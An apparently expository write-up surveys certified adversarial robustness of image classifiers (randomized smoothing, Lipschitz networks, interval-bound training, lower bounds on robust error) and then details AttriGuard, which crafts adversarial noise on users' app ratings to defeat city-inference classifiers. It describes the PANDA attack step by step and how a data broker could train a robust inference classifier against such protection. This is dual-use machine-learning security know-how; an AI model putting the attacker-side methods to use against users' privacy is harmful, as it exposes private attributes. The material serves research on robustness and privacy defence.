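On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Clean accuracy fell from 67% for the classifier used at the smallest radius to 44% for the one used at the largest. (The paper's summary gives σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2, which is above the sampling limit. Its full results give σ = 1.)

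*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) describes the extreme case, in which the random noise is so wide that the smoothed classifier gives almost every input the same label. The classifier would then be as robust as desired, but useless.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers still use the 2019 recipe. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, sets σ to 0.25 and abstains when the lower limit on p is below one half. The strongest smoothed classifiers on ImageNet also use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) outperformed every other kind of method in its ImageNet comparison except those based on diffusion models, and it ran 9 to 12 times faster than those.

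Another approach gives L2 certificates without any sampling. In a Lipschitz network, the design of each layer ensures that the output never changes by more than the input does. A single run then gives a certified radius, which depends on how far the top label leads. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design up to two billion parameters and report the best results so far for networks of this kind:

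| Data | Clean accuracy | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are much better than those from 2019 at similar radii. But on ImageNet, smoothing had already reached 37% certified accuracy at a radius of 1 in 2019. Although that figure comes from only 500 images and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, the gap is large enough that smoothing is probably still better at large radii.

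Some newer methods report much higher certified accuracy by replacing the sampling with an approximation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. However, the method computes the random noise's effect on a linear approximation of the network, so its radii are only as reliable as that approximation.

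For L-infinity noise, the usual approach is certified training with interval bounds. It starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel could take within the noise budget, then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. For example, if a is between 0.5 and 0.7 and b is between 0.3 and 0.5, then 2a − b must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The final intervals contain every output the attacker could cause, and training pushes the correct label's lowest possible score above the other labels' highest.

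Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combine interval bounds with a second loss, which trains the network to match an adversarially trained teacher. They compare their method, AD-CERT, with earlier ones, including SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz design. (TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.)

| Data and noise budget | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
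|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The best figure at 8/255, 40.4%, is far below the 75.3% that RobustBench's leader scores under AutoAttack at the same budget, partly because adversarially trained networks are very hard to verify. The teacher at 8/255 had 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verification software couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The AD-CERT network had 36.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified accuracy, so the proofs covered nearly all of its robustness. However, its clean accuracy was about 20 points lower than the teacher's.

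### Small changes to every pixel

An L2 certificate also covers some L-infinity noise. For an input with n entries, a certified radius R covers all L-infinity noise below R/√n, because the L2 length of such noise is below R. For R = 0.64, this shrinks quickly as images get larger:

| Data | Entries | L-infinity noise covered |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 5.8/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.9/255 |
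| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.42/255 |

A certificate would need an L2 radius of about 6.1 to cover RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255. Cohen and colleagues report results up to a radius of 3, where only 12% of images had a certificate.

Three papers in 2020 showed that changing the type of random noise can't solve this problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider a classifier that adds up all n entries and compares the total with a threshold. As in the earlier weighted-sum example, random changes mostly cancel while crafted ones add up, so crafted noise of e per entry shifts the total as much as the random noise does once e·n reaches σ√n, or e reaches σ/√n. Smoothing certificates must hold for any f, so they have to allow for this classifier too.

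They also show that uniform noise in a cube, as in region-based classification, is worse. If the cube reaches r in each direction, the certified L-infinity radius is always below 2r/n. With Cao and Gong's r of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, the limit is about 0.000013, or a three-hundredth of one brightness step. Region voting withstands more noise than this in practice, but the vote counts alone can't prove it. However, Yang and colleagues found cube noise the best choice for certifying robustness to L1 noise.

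In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) show that certifying a fixed L-infinity radius requires more noise as the input dimension n grows. The noise variance must grow in proportion to n for at least 99% of the entries. Because brightness stays between 0 and 1, they conclude that the noise eventually drowns out the image. They also show that smoothing can't certify an L-infinity radius much larger than the L2 radius divided by √n.

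This conclusion is a little too pessimistic for photographs. Cohen and colleagues point out that people can still recognise a high-resolution image under noise that would ruin a small one. If an image doubles in width and height, a classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the random noise. It can therefore use twice the σ and certify twice the L2 radius. Since √n also doubles, the L-infinity radius stays the same. But this works only when the extra pixels repeat information the smaller image already had, and a longer list of page likes may not have that repetition.

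Yang and colleagues proved a more general limit, which holds even if the random noise varies from one input to another. They require only that inputs a distance of 1 apart remain distinguishable after smoothing. Any such method that relies on p alone can certify at most a constant radius in L2 and a radius proportional to 1/√n in L-infinity. Using more information about f might avoid the limit, but the one algorithm they cite for this was 100 times slower. Interval bounds and Lipschitz networks avoid it because they use information about the network itself.

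### What a certificate guarantees

A certified radius of 0.64 means that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within an L2 distance of 0.64 of the original input, with at most a 0.1% chance that sampling error made the radius too large. The radius applies only to that original input, and other inputs may have no certificate. The certificate guarantees only that the label doesn't change, so a wrong label can have a large certified radius.

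Noise larger than R may or may not change the smoothed classifier's label. Some classifier with the same p fails at that size, but the one in use may not. Cohen and colleagues construct an f for which the smoothed classifier gives every input the same label, yet the certified radius at one point can be arbitrarily small. With a linear classifier and two labels, by contrast, R is exactly the distance to the boundary, so well-aimed noise just larger than R always changes the label.

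Any finite number of samples gives a finite certified radius R, so the guarantee never covers noise of every size. This limit comes from proving robustness by sampling, and it doesn't show that larger noise would fool the classifier. Jia and Gong's speculation that robust classifiers always fail at large enough noise therefore needs a separate argument.

### What a protector can learn from the radius

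If a protector knew the inference attacker's smoothed classifier, the certified radius R would be the least noise worth trying, since anything smaller can't change the prediction. Certified accuracy gives the same information about a whole population. At σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier certified 43% of images at a radius of 0.5, so noise smaller than 0.5 can't change the predictions for at least those images, though it may for others.

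Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give a limit on accuracy loss that doesn't require a radius for each input. If a classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and answers after a single run, crafted noise of L2 length a lowers its average accuracy by at most 2Φ(a/2σ) − 1. At σ = 0.5, crafted noise of length 0.25 lowers the attacker's average accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, and a protector who wants to lower it by 50 points needs noise of length at least 0.67.

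Page likes are either 0 or 1, so changing k of them gives an L2 length of √k, and a radius of 0.64 doesn't cover even one changed like. The largest radius at σ = 0.5 covers three changed likes, and the largest at σ = 1 covers 14. But random noise with σ = 1 is as large as the difference between liking a page and not liking it, so the classifier would probably lose much of its accuracy. Blum and colleagues mention earlier work that certifies robustness to L0 noise using discrete random changes, which suits this kind of data better.

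The inference attacker can also calculate the certified radius for the protected data. If the radius is larger than the protector's noise, the original data must have had the same label, so the attacker knows that the protection failed. Publishing the noise budget therefore helps the attacker identify the people whose noise didn't work. When the noise does work, the certified radius is never larger than the noise (apart from sampling errors), so the attacker would have to treat those labels as doubtful.

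A protector may also be able to keep the attribute private by making the classifier abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues note that noise slightly shorter than R can cause this by bringing the vote close to a tie. An attacker could respond by drawing more samples or accepting the leading label anyway.

An inference attacker may have little reason to use smoothing, because they only need to be right often enough and don't need a proof that the system is safe. For L2 noise of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the top classifier on RobustBench has 95.5% clean accuracy and 87.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 66% and 43% for the smoothed classifier from 2019. A protector is therefore more likely to face an adversarially trained classifier, which has no certified radius to use in planning the noise.

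## Does every classifier fail at large enough noise?

Jia and Gong's speculation is true of any classifier that doesn't give every input the same label. But the short proof allows noise that replaces the entire input, so the result is of little use to a protector, who needs to know the smallest amount of noise that no classifier could withstand. Researchers have bounded that amount in several ways, with very different results for different kinds of data.

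### Two short proofs

If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, then any input x has a different label from at least one of them, say b. Adding the noise d = b − x turns x into b and so changes its label. An attacker with no limit on the noise can therefore change the label of every input, however the classifier was trained. The only exceptions are classifiers that give every input the same label, as a smoothed classifier does when its random noise is wide enough, and an inference attacker can't learn anything about anyone from these.

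*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this fact to check attacks. With unlimited noise, an attack should succeed on every input, since it can turn the input into a real member of another class. If it doesn't, the attack contains a mistake.

For images, a second proof gives a specific noise budget at which every classifier fails. Every pixel lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. Any label the classifier gives that square is right for only one class, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Choosing the label at random doesn't raise this limit, because the probabilities of the ten labels add up to 1.

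This attack works without any knowledge of the classifier, and no training method can prevent it. But it needs a noise budget about 16 times the usual 8/255, and it leaves a grey square that people can't classify either.

### Pairs of inputs that cannot both be safe

Large enough noise can turn every image into the same grey, but two images may become identical with much less noise. If a cat picture and a dog picture differ by at most 2ε in every entry, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both. For example, when ε is 0.1, entries of 0.3 and 0.5 can both become 0.4. Whatever label the classifier gives the halfway picture, that label is wrong for at least one of the originals, which therefore has an adversarial example.

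The distance between classes is therefore a natural yardstick for noise, and *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) already used it as one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured it on four collections of images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last column is half the measured distance, the budget at which the closest pair of training images first conflicts:

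| Data | Usual L-infinity budget | Smallest distance between classes | First conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. On CIFAR-10, the first conflict occurs at a noise level of about 27/255, more than three times the usual budget.

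They also proved that separation is enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose members of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest member. Noise smaller than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to r.

This classifier measures distances to every possible member of a class, but a real classifier has only the training images. The existing training methods that Yang and colleagues tested did much better on training images than on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses the amount of training data. So low robust accuracy at 8/255 is weak evidence that no better classifier exists.

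### Counting the unavoidable mistakes

A single close pair costs a classifier only one mistake. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, count all the unavoidable mistakes for two classes:

1. Take the same number of images from each class.
2. Pair each image in one class with an image in the other, so that as many pairs as possible are within 2ε.
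3. Count one mistake for each of those close pairs.

With 2,000 images per class and 600 close pairs, every classifier makes at least 600 mistakes on the 4,000 images, an error rate of 15%. Each image belongs to only one pair because a strange-looking 7 might be close to hundreds of 3s, and a classifier could get all of those 3s right by getting only that 7 wrong.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here, matching two images costs 0 if they are within 2ε and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost, then

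lowest possible error = (1 − C) / 2

In the example, C is 1,400/2,000, or 0.7. The result is exact, since some classifier achieves this error on the chosen images.

For L-infinity noise, the lowest possible error on two MNIST classes is almost zero at every budget below 0.5 and jumps to 50% at 0.5. On two CIFAR-10 classes, it rises above zero only after 0.2. By that point, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the noise makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. The distances between these images therefore don't rule out a classifier that stays robust up to about the noise level at which people can no longer recognise them.

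Trained networks fail at much smaller noise than the best possible classifier does. Adversarial training with L2 noise stopped converging above a noise length of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The limit was lower on CIFAR-10 even though its classes were further apart and reducing the best possible classifier to guessing took much more noise there.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the calculation to more than two classes, where comparing pairs of images is no longer enough. Suppose there are three images from three classes, and noise can make any two of them identical but not all three. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can protect only one of the images, while one that picks at random between the two possible originals can be right half the time on all three.

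On a CIFAR-10 problem with planes, birds and ships, a TRADES network misclassified about 60% of the images at some L2 budgets where the best possible error was near zero. Larger networks helped only slightly. Certified classifiers had a similar gap. On all ten classes, the best one found had 60% error at an L2 budget of 1, where the lowest possible error on the training images was zero.

Other kinds of data have a much lower limit. Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the case of two bell-shaped classes with centres at μ and −μ, in which each entry varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. L-infinity noise can move each entry's average towards zero by up to ε, which leaves mᵢ = max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0). The lowest possible error is then

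1 − Φ( √(m₁² + … + mₙ²) )

With 100 entries and every μᵢ equal to 0.2, the best classifier is wrong 2.3% of the time without noise. Its error rises to 15.9% at ε = 0.1, and at ε = 0.2 it does no better than chance. Noise of 0.2 is only a fifth of the natural variation in each entry, but it removes all the evidence because each entry provides so little.

Inferring someone's city from app ratings is probably more like this example than like reading digits. A single rating is usually weak evidence of where a person lives, so the classifier has to combine many ratings.

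### Why high dimensions can make small noise enough

Several researchers have proved that small noise defeats every classifier if the data spread widely through a space with many dimensions. This effect is called concentration of measure, and it can be seen on a sphere. On an ordinary globe with a radius of 1, about 5% of the southern hemisphere lies within 0.05 of the equator, but on a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the share is at least 97%. A point's height above or below the equator is one of 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so it is typically about 0.018.

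No other boundary does better. The isoperimetric inequality shows that, among all regions covering half the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points close to it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use this to prove that, for a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere, the share of points that it misclassifies or that have an adversarial example within ε is at least

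1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

V is the class's highest density relative to a uniform distribution over the sphere, so V = 2 for a class that fills a hemisphere evenly. The formula assumes nothing about how the classifier works. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains that half-spaces take the place of hemispheres when the data is Gaussian. The half-space, which is the worst case in a smoothing certificate, is the best case here.

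The same geometry can place many inputs close to an error, even when a classifier makes few ordinary errors and the classes never touch. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem with the two classes on concentric spheres, where a perfect classifier exists. If a classifier errs on 0.1% of a sphere with radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, then by the isoperimetric inequality at least half the sphere lies within about 0.056 of an error.

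Mahloujifar and colleagues (2018) also derive adversarial errors from ordinary ones. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that this approach gives no bound for a classifier without ordinary errors and applies only above a certain amount of noise. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) adds that these results, and similar ones by Fawzi and colleagues, measure the size of each class against a uniform distribution, though photographs are far from uniformly distributed.

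### What happens to the bounds on real images

Pixel values fill a cube rather than a sphere. For L2 noise in a cube, Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound:

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, and the result again assumes that the classifier gives the class's label to at most half the space. If a class fills half the cube evenly, U is 2, and noise of length 1 is enough for more than 99.9% of its points. That is tiny compared with the diagonal of a cube with 3,072 dimensions, which is about 55 long. In a version for L0 noise, changing 120 of the 3,072 entries is enough for at least 96% of such a class.

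But U grows enormously when a class occupies less of the cube. If the class fills a smaller cube with sides half as long, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the bound guarantees nothing until the noise reaches a length of about 18.4. For comparison, turning any CIFAR-10 image plain grey takes noise of length at most 27.7. Real photographs occupy far less of the cube than this because their neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the theorem is probably no use for photographs at ordinary noise budgets.

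The number of dimensions alone doesn't determine whether every classifier fails, either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that the L2 noise needed to defeat every classifier grows by exactly a factor of b, as does the L2 norm of the image. In this sense, larger images are no easier to attack, although ordinary training makes them seem easier.

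Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10, which has nearly the same number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They suspect that CIFAR-10's more varied images lower the fundamental limit on robustness, and that the adversarially trained MNIST networks were already close to their limit. The transport calculations suggest otherwise, since they leave a lot of room for better classifiers on both datasets.

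I think neither side has settled this, because distances between sampled images can be very misleading in high dimensions.

If points are drawn at random from two opposite hemispheres in 3,072 dimensions, at least 97% of them lie within 0.05 of the true boundary. But nearly all the points are about 1.4 apart, and even among thousands of them the closest pair is more than 1.3 apart, so measuring these distances would suggest that the two classes are safe up to noise of about 0.65. Yang and colleagues accept that the separation they measured in their image collections isn't guaranteed for all possible images.

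These theorems also don't rule out a robust classifier that declines to answer for most of the input space, though an attacker could then use small noise to make it decline. Shafahi and colleagues add that adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to compute. They conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how the noise is measured.

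### When the noise changes the right answer

In the hemisphere example, noise that moves a point across the equator changes its true class, so the classifier should change its answer. Large noise can also change the true class of an image. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, limits noise to sizes that should leave the true label unchanged. With larger noise, a changed answer may no longer be a mistake.

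When the noise is large, a classifier can fail by being too stable. According to Addepalli and colleagues' summary, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. Sensitivity-based examples change the classifier's answer but not a person's, and invariance-based examples do the reverse. Training against very large noise reduces sensitivity-based examples but can create more invariance-based ones.

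*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that for at least half the images in MNIST, another image with a different label lies within an L2 distance of 9. A network that labelled the first image correctly and kept that label under all noise up to that size would mislabel the second.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 often changes what a person sees when it targets a very robust network. Addepalli and colleagues treat noise of that size as too small to do this. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which left 2,629 altered test images that fooled it. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then classified those images.

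The people correctly classified about 64% of the images that the network got wrong. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy was 90.5%. GPT-4's was 85.3%. The study counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object of the labelled class. Without the invalid images, robust accuracy rises to 79.5% for the network and 96.5% for the people.

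The same paper predicts how far adversarial training could go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the loss to

A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. More weights and more data shrink the first two terms, but E remains. They convert this remaining loss into a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality.

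The match with the human score is striking, but both figures are uncertain. All three people belonged to the research team, and they misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so noise doesn't explain all their errors. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The best network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, while reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰. The best later networks score 75%, which is too far below 90% to test the prediction.

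The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which noise made for ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look, while noise made for robust networks fooled them more easily. An attacker trying to evade a more robust classifier may therefore also change what people see in the image, so the attack fails if they are meant to see the original object.

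### A protector has a different limit

Changing someone's app ratings doesn't change where that person lives. The private attribute is a fact about the person, so noise can't make an attacker's wrong inference correct. Utility loss is the only limit on the protector, who could even replace a Boston resident's ratings with those of someone in Chicago. The equivalent in an image test would be swapping a cat picture for a dog picture, which wouldn't count as fooling the classifier because the correct label would change too.

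Rating profiles also lack the separation between classes that could let an image classifier withstand noise. Two people can have identical ratings but live in different cities, so no classifier can be right about both, even without noise. Noise creates more of these conflicts. If the profiles of two people from different cities differ in eight ratings, changing four in each can make them identical.

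For page likes, the counterpart of the grey image is an empty profile. A user with six likes can empty their profile by removing all six, and the attacker's classifier must then give them the same output as every other user with an empty profile. This works against any classifier, but it removes everything the recommendations depend on.

Even the first proof can fail if the kind of noise is limited. Suppose a classifier predicts "Boston" for anyone who has rated the Boston transport system's app. If such a user lets the protector add ratings but not change existing ones, no amount of noise will change that prediction. Jia and Gong's speculation therefore requires that the protector can alter any entry.

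The protector can know that effective noise exists without knowing how to find it. In the proofs, the noise is chosen for a fixed classifier, but the protector has to publish the data without seeing the classifier. Adding a rating may lower one classifier's score for Boston and raise another's. Only noise that erases the evidence, as solid grey does to an image, avoids this problem.

With smaller noise, the protector depends on the noise transferring from a substitute classifier to the target. Jia and Gong suggest crafting the noise against several classifiers at once, as well as adding more of it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises people testing defences to use a substitute as similar as possible to the target, and recommends adversarially trained networks as substitutes. The second recommendation also makes sense for a protector who expects a robust classifier.

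Changing the answer doesn't always protect someone, because the original answer may have been wrong. Suppose an attacker is right about 70% of people on an attribute with two possible values. Noise that flips every answer cuts the attacker's accuracy to 30%, but an attacker who realises this can reverse the answers and get back to 70%.

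## AttriGuard: adversarial noise on a user's public data

AttriGuard chooses at random which answer the classifier should give, then looks for the smallest change to the user's data that produces it. The choice is random because an attacker could reverse a defence that always flipped the classifier's answer. AttriGuard's 2018 test also seems to be the only one that tried adversarial training, distillation and region voting against the same protective noise.

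In the main example, the public data is a list x of app ratings, with one entry per app. An entry is 0 if the user hasn't rated the app. Otherwise it is the user's rating of one to five stars, scaled to between 0.2 and 1. The private attribute is the user's city. AttriGuard runs on the user's own device and has access to the ratings but not the city. It trains its own classifier C on data from people who publish both. C gives each city i a score Cᵢ(x) and predicts the city with the highest score.

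With 10,000 apps there are 6¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible profiles, so the software can't consider every change. *AttriGuard* groups the changes by the city that C infers from the changed profile. Phase I finds one small change in each group, and Phase II picks one of these.

### Phase I: a small change for every answer

For each city i, the software looks for noise rᵢ that solves

minimise ‖r‖₀, subject to C(x + r) = i

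where ‖r‖₀ is the L0 size of the noise. If C already infers city i, the noise is zero.

Users choose whether the software may change their existing ratings, add new ones, or do both. For page likes, changing an existing entry means removing the like.

The search algorithm, PANDA, adapts the saliency-map attack to these policies:

1. Compute the gradient of city i's score Cᵢ with respect to the ratings.
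2. For each entry that the policy allows it to raise, multiply the gradient by the room above, 1 − xⱼ. For each entry that it may lower, multiply the negative of the gradient by the room below, xⱼ.
3. Change the entry with the largest product by a step τ, without leaving the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat until C infers city i or the number of steps reaches a limit.

Jia and Gong set τ to 1, so each step either gives an app five stars or removes its rating. Suppose the gradient is 2 for an unrated app and −3 for an app with four stars. Giving the unrated app five stars would raise the score by about 1 × 2 = 2, and removing the four-star rating would raise it by about 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so PANDA removes the rating first. The original saliency-map attack either raises every entry it changes or lowers every one, so it can't mix the two kinds of step and needs more changes.

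PANDA doesn't guarantee the smallest possible noise. It takes the best single step each time, and it looks only at the target city's score, even when the same step also raises another city's score. In practice it compares well with the standard attacks. The table shows how often each one found working noise, and how long it took to cover 25 cities for one user, when C was a logistic regression or a neural network:

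| Attack | Success, regression | Success, network | Seconds, regression | Seconds, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-sign | 100% | 100% | 7.6 | 84 |
| Saliency-map | 100% | 100% | 9.0 | 295 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 75% | 71% | 7,406 | 1,067,610 |
| PANDA | 100% | 100% | 8.7 | 272 |

The gradient-sign attack is fast but changes orders of magnitude more ratings than the others. Carlini and Wagner's attack fails on a quarter or more of the cities because ratings come in whole stars, and rounding the noise can undo its effect. On the neural network, the attack also took more than 12 days per user.

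If the user allows only one kind of change, there may be no noise that works. AttriGuard then overrides the user's choice and allows both kinds, so a user who wanted to keep every genuine rating could lose some.

### Phase II: drawing the answer at random

The software can't tell which city would be a wrong answer, so it sets a target probability distribution p over the possible answers. This can be uniform or match the share of people who live in each city. If the attacker's classifier gave answer i with probability pᵢ for every user, the answer would carry no information about the user.

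Some answers need more noise than others, so the user also sets a budget b for the expected number of changed ratings. The software then chooses the probability Mᵢ of using each noise rᵢ:

minimise Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/Mᵢ), subject to Σᵢ Mᵢ‖rᵢ‖₀ ≤ b and Σᵢ Mᵢ = 1

The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES also uses. If the budget is large enough, M equals p. Otherwise the solution is

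Mᵢ = pᵢ / (μ‖rᵢ‖₀ + λ)

The constants μ and λ are chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1 and the expected noise equals b. Multiplying both sides by the bracket and summing over all the cities gives μb + λ = 1, which leaves one unknown to solve for numerically. Answers that need a lot of noise become less likely, but none gets a probability of zero, because the divergence is infinite if Mᵢ is zero while pᵢ is not.

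Take three cities with p = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), where C already infers the first city and moving to the others takes 4 and 8 changed ratings. Drawing directly from p would change 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 ratings on average. With a budget of 2, λ is about 0.771 and μ about 0.114, and the software leaves the data alone more often:

| Noise sizes | Budget b | No change | Second city | Third city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
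| 0, 4, 8 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0, 8, 16 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0, 8, 16 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The budget is an average. In this example, a user with a budget of 2 has 0, 4 or 8 ratings changed.

The last two rows show what happens if a robust classifier doubles the noise needed. At the same budget, the data goes out unchanged 82% of the time, and C then infers the same city it would have without the defence. Bringing that share back down to 65% takes a budget of 4. So a robust classifier can help the attacker even if enough noise would still fool it, because the budget allows that much noise less often.

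This assumes that the protector crafts the noise on a substitute as robust as the attacker's classifier. With an ordinary substitute, the software would still find noise of size 4 and 8 and use it just as often, but the noise might not change the robust classifier's prediction. The user would then have a less accurate profile and little protection.

### Inferring a city from app ratings

Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on 16,238 people who had rated apps on Google Play and listed a city on Google+. The data covers 10,000 popular apps and 25 cities. Each person had rated at least 10 of the apps, and 23.2 on average. The attacker trained on 90% of the people and tried to infer the cities of the rest. Unless stated otherwise, the protector used a logistic regression to craft the noise, set p to each city's share of the training users, and could both change and add ratings.

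Without any noise, the attackers' accuracy was:

| Attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 44% |
| Logistic regression | 43% |
| Distilled network | 40% |
| Neural network | 39% |
| Adversarially trained network | 39% |
| Region voting | 38% |
| Network with low-rank denoising | 27% |
| Always guessing the commonest city | 10% |

When AttriGuard changed 3 to 4 ratings on average, several of these attackers were less accurate than always guessing the most common city. The logistic regression attacker's accuracy fell fastest, as one would expect when the protector also uses logistic regression.

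Accuracy can fall below 10% because the software spreads its answers over many cities. If it could always draw from p, the answer would match the real city with probability Σpᵢ², which is less than the share of the most common city. But accuracy below 10% gives users no further protection, because the attacker can ignore the ratings and guess the most common city for everyone.

Four ratings are about a sixth of the 23 that an average user has given, although they are only 0.04% of the 10,000 entries.

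The attacker was less accurate when target cities were drawn by population share than when they were drawn uniformly, especially at larger budgets. This is puzzling because, with an unlimited budget and perfect transfer, a uniform draw from 25 cities would match the user's real city 4% of the time, and a draw by population would match it more often. The paper attributes the result to users from rare cities getting unchanged data less often. This is true, but users from common cities get unchanged data more often, and there are more of them. Perhaps moving a profile towards a common city takes fewer changes, or that kind of noise transfers better.

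### The three robust classifiers

All three robust attackers used the same design as the plain neural network, which had a single hidden layer of 30,000 neurons.

For adversarial training, the attacker ran AttriGuard on the training users and trained the network on the altered profiles. As the noise grew, this network's accuracy stayed close to the plain network's. Jia and Gong attribute this to adversarial training being weak against multi-step attacks such as PANDA. That weakness is well established for networks trained on one-step noise, but this network was trained on PANDA's noise, so the explanation doesn't fit very well.

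The attacker trained on the same kind of profile that it would face later, but gained nothing from it. Either the changes removed most of the evidence about a user's city, or about 14,600 sparse profiles were too few for the network to learn from the evidence that remained. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because an attacker can collect more profiles, which would help only if the second explanation is correct.

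The distilled network did slightly better than the plain one. The paper attributes this to distillation's resistance to saliency-map attacks. But that resistance depended on the distilled network's own gradients, and PANDA searched for noise using a logistic regression instead. The distilled network was also one percentage point more accurate to begin with, which could account for much of the difference.

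Region voting used 100 random copies of each profile, drawn from a cube that reached 0.05 in each direction, or a quarter of a star on this scale. The cube was this small because accuracy fell sharply with a larger one. PANDA adds and removes whole ratings, so none of the random copies could restore a missing rating or cancel a false one. The paper plots the accuracy of region voting but doesn't discuss it separately, and concludes that AttriGuard remains effective against all three robust classifiers.

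That conclusion is fair for the classifiers tested, but those classifiers were weak even in 2018. Mądry and colleagues had published their min-max training the year before, yet neither *AttriGuard* nor the 2019 chapter by Jia and Gong tests it.

The usual PGD budget would be as unsuitable for star ratings as for page likes. A serious attacker would instead train against all profiles that differ in up to, say, four ratings, using something like PANDA to search for the worst one after each update. PANDA needed about 11 seconds per target city on the protector's neural network, so one pass through the training users would take around 44 hours at that speed. That is slow, but a data broker could probably manage it, especially with newer hardware.

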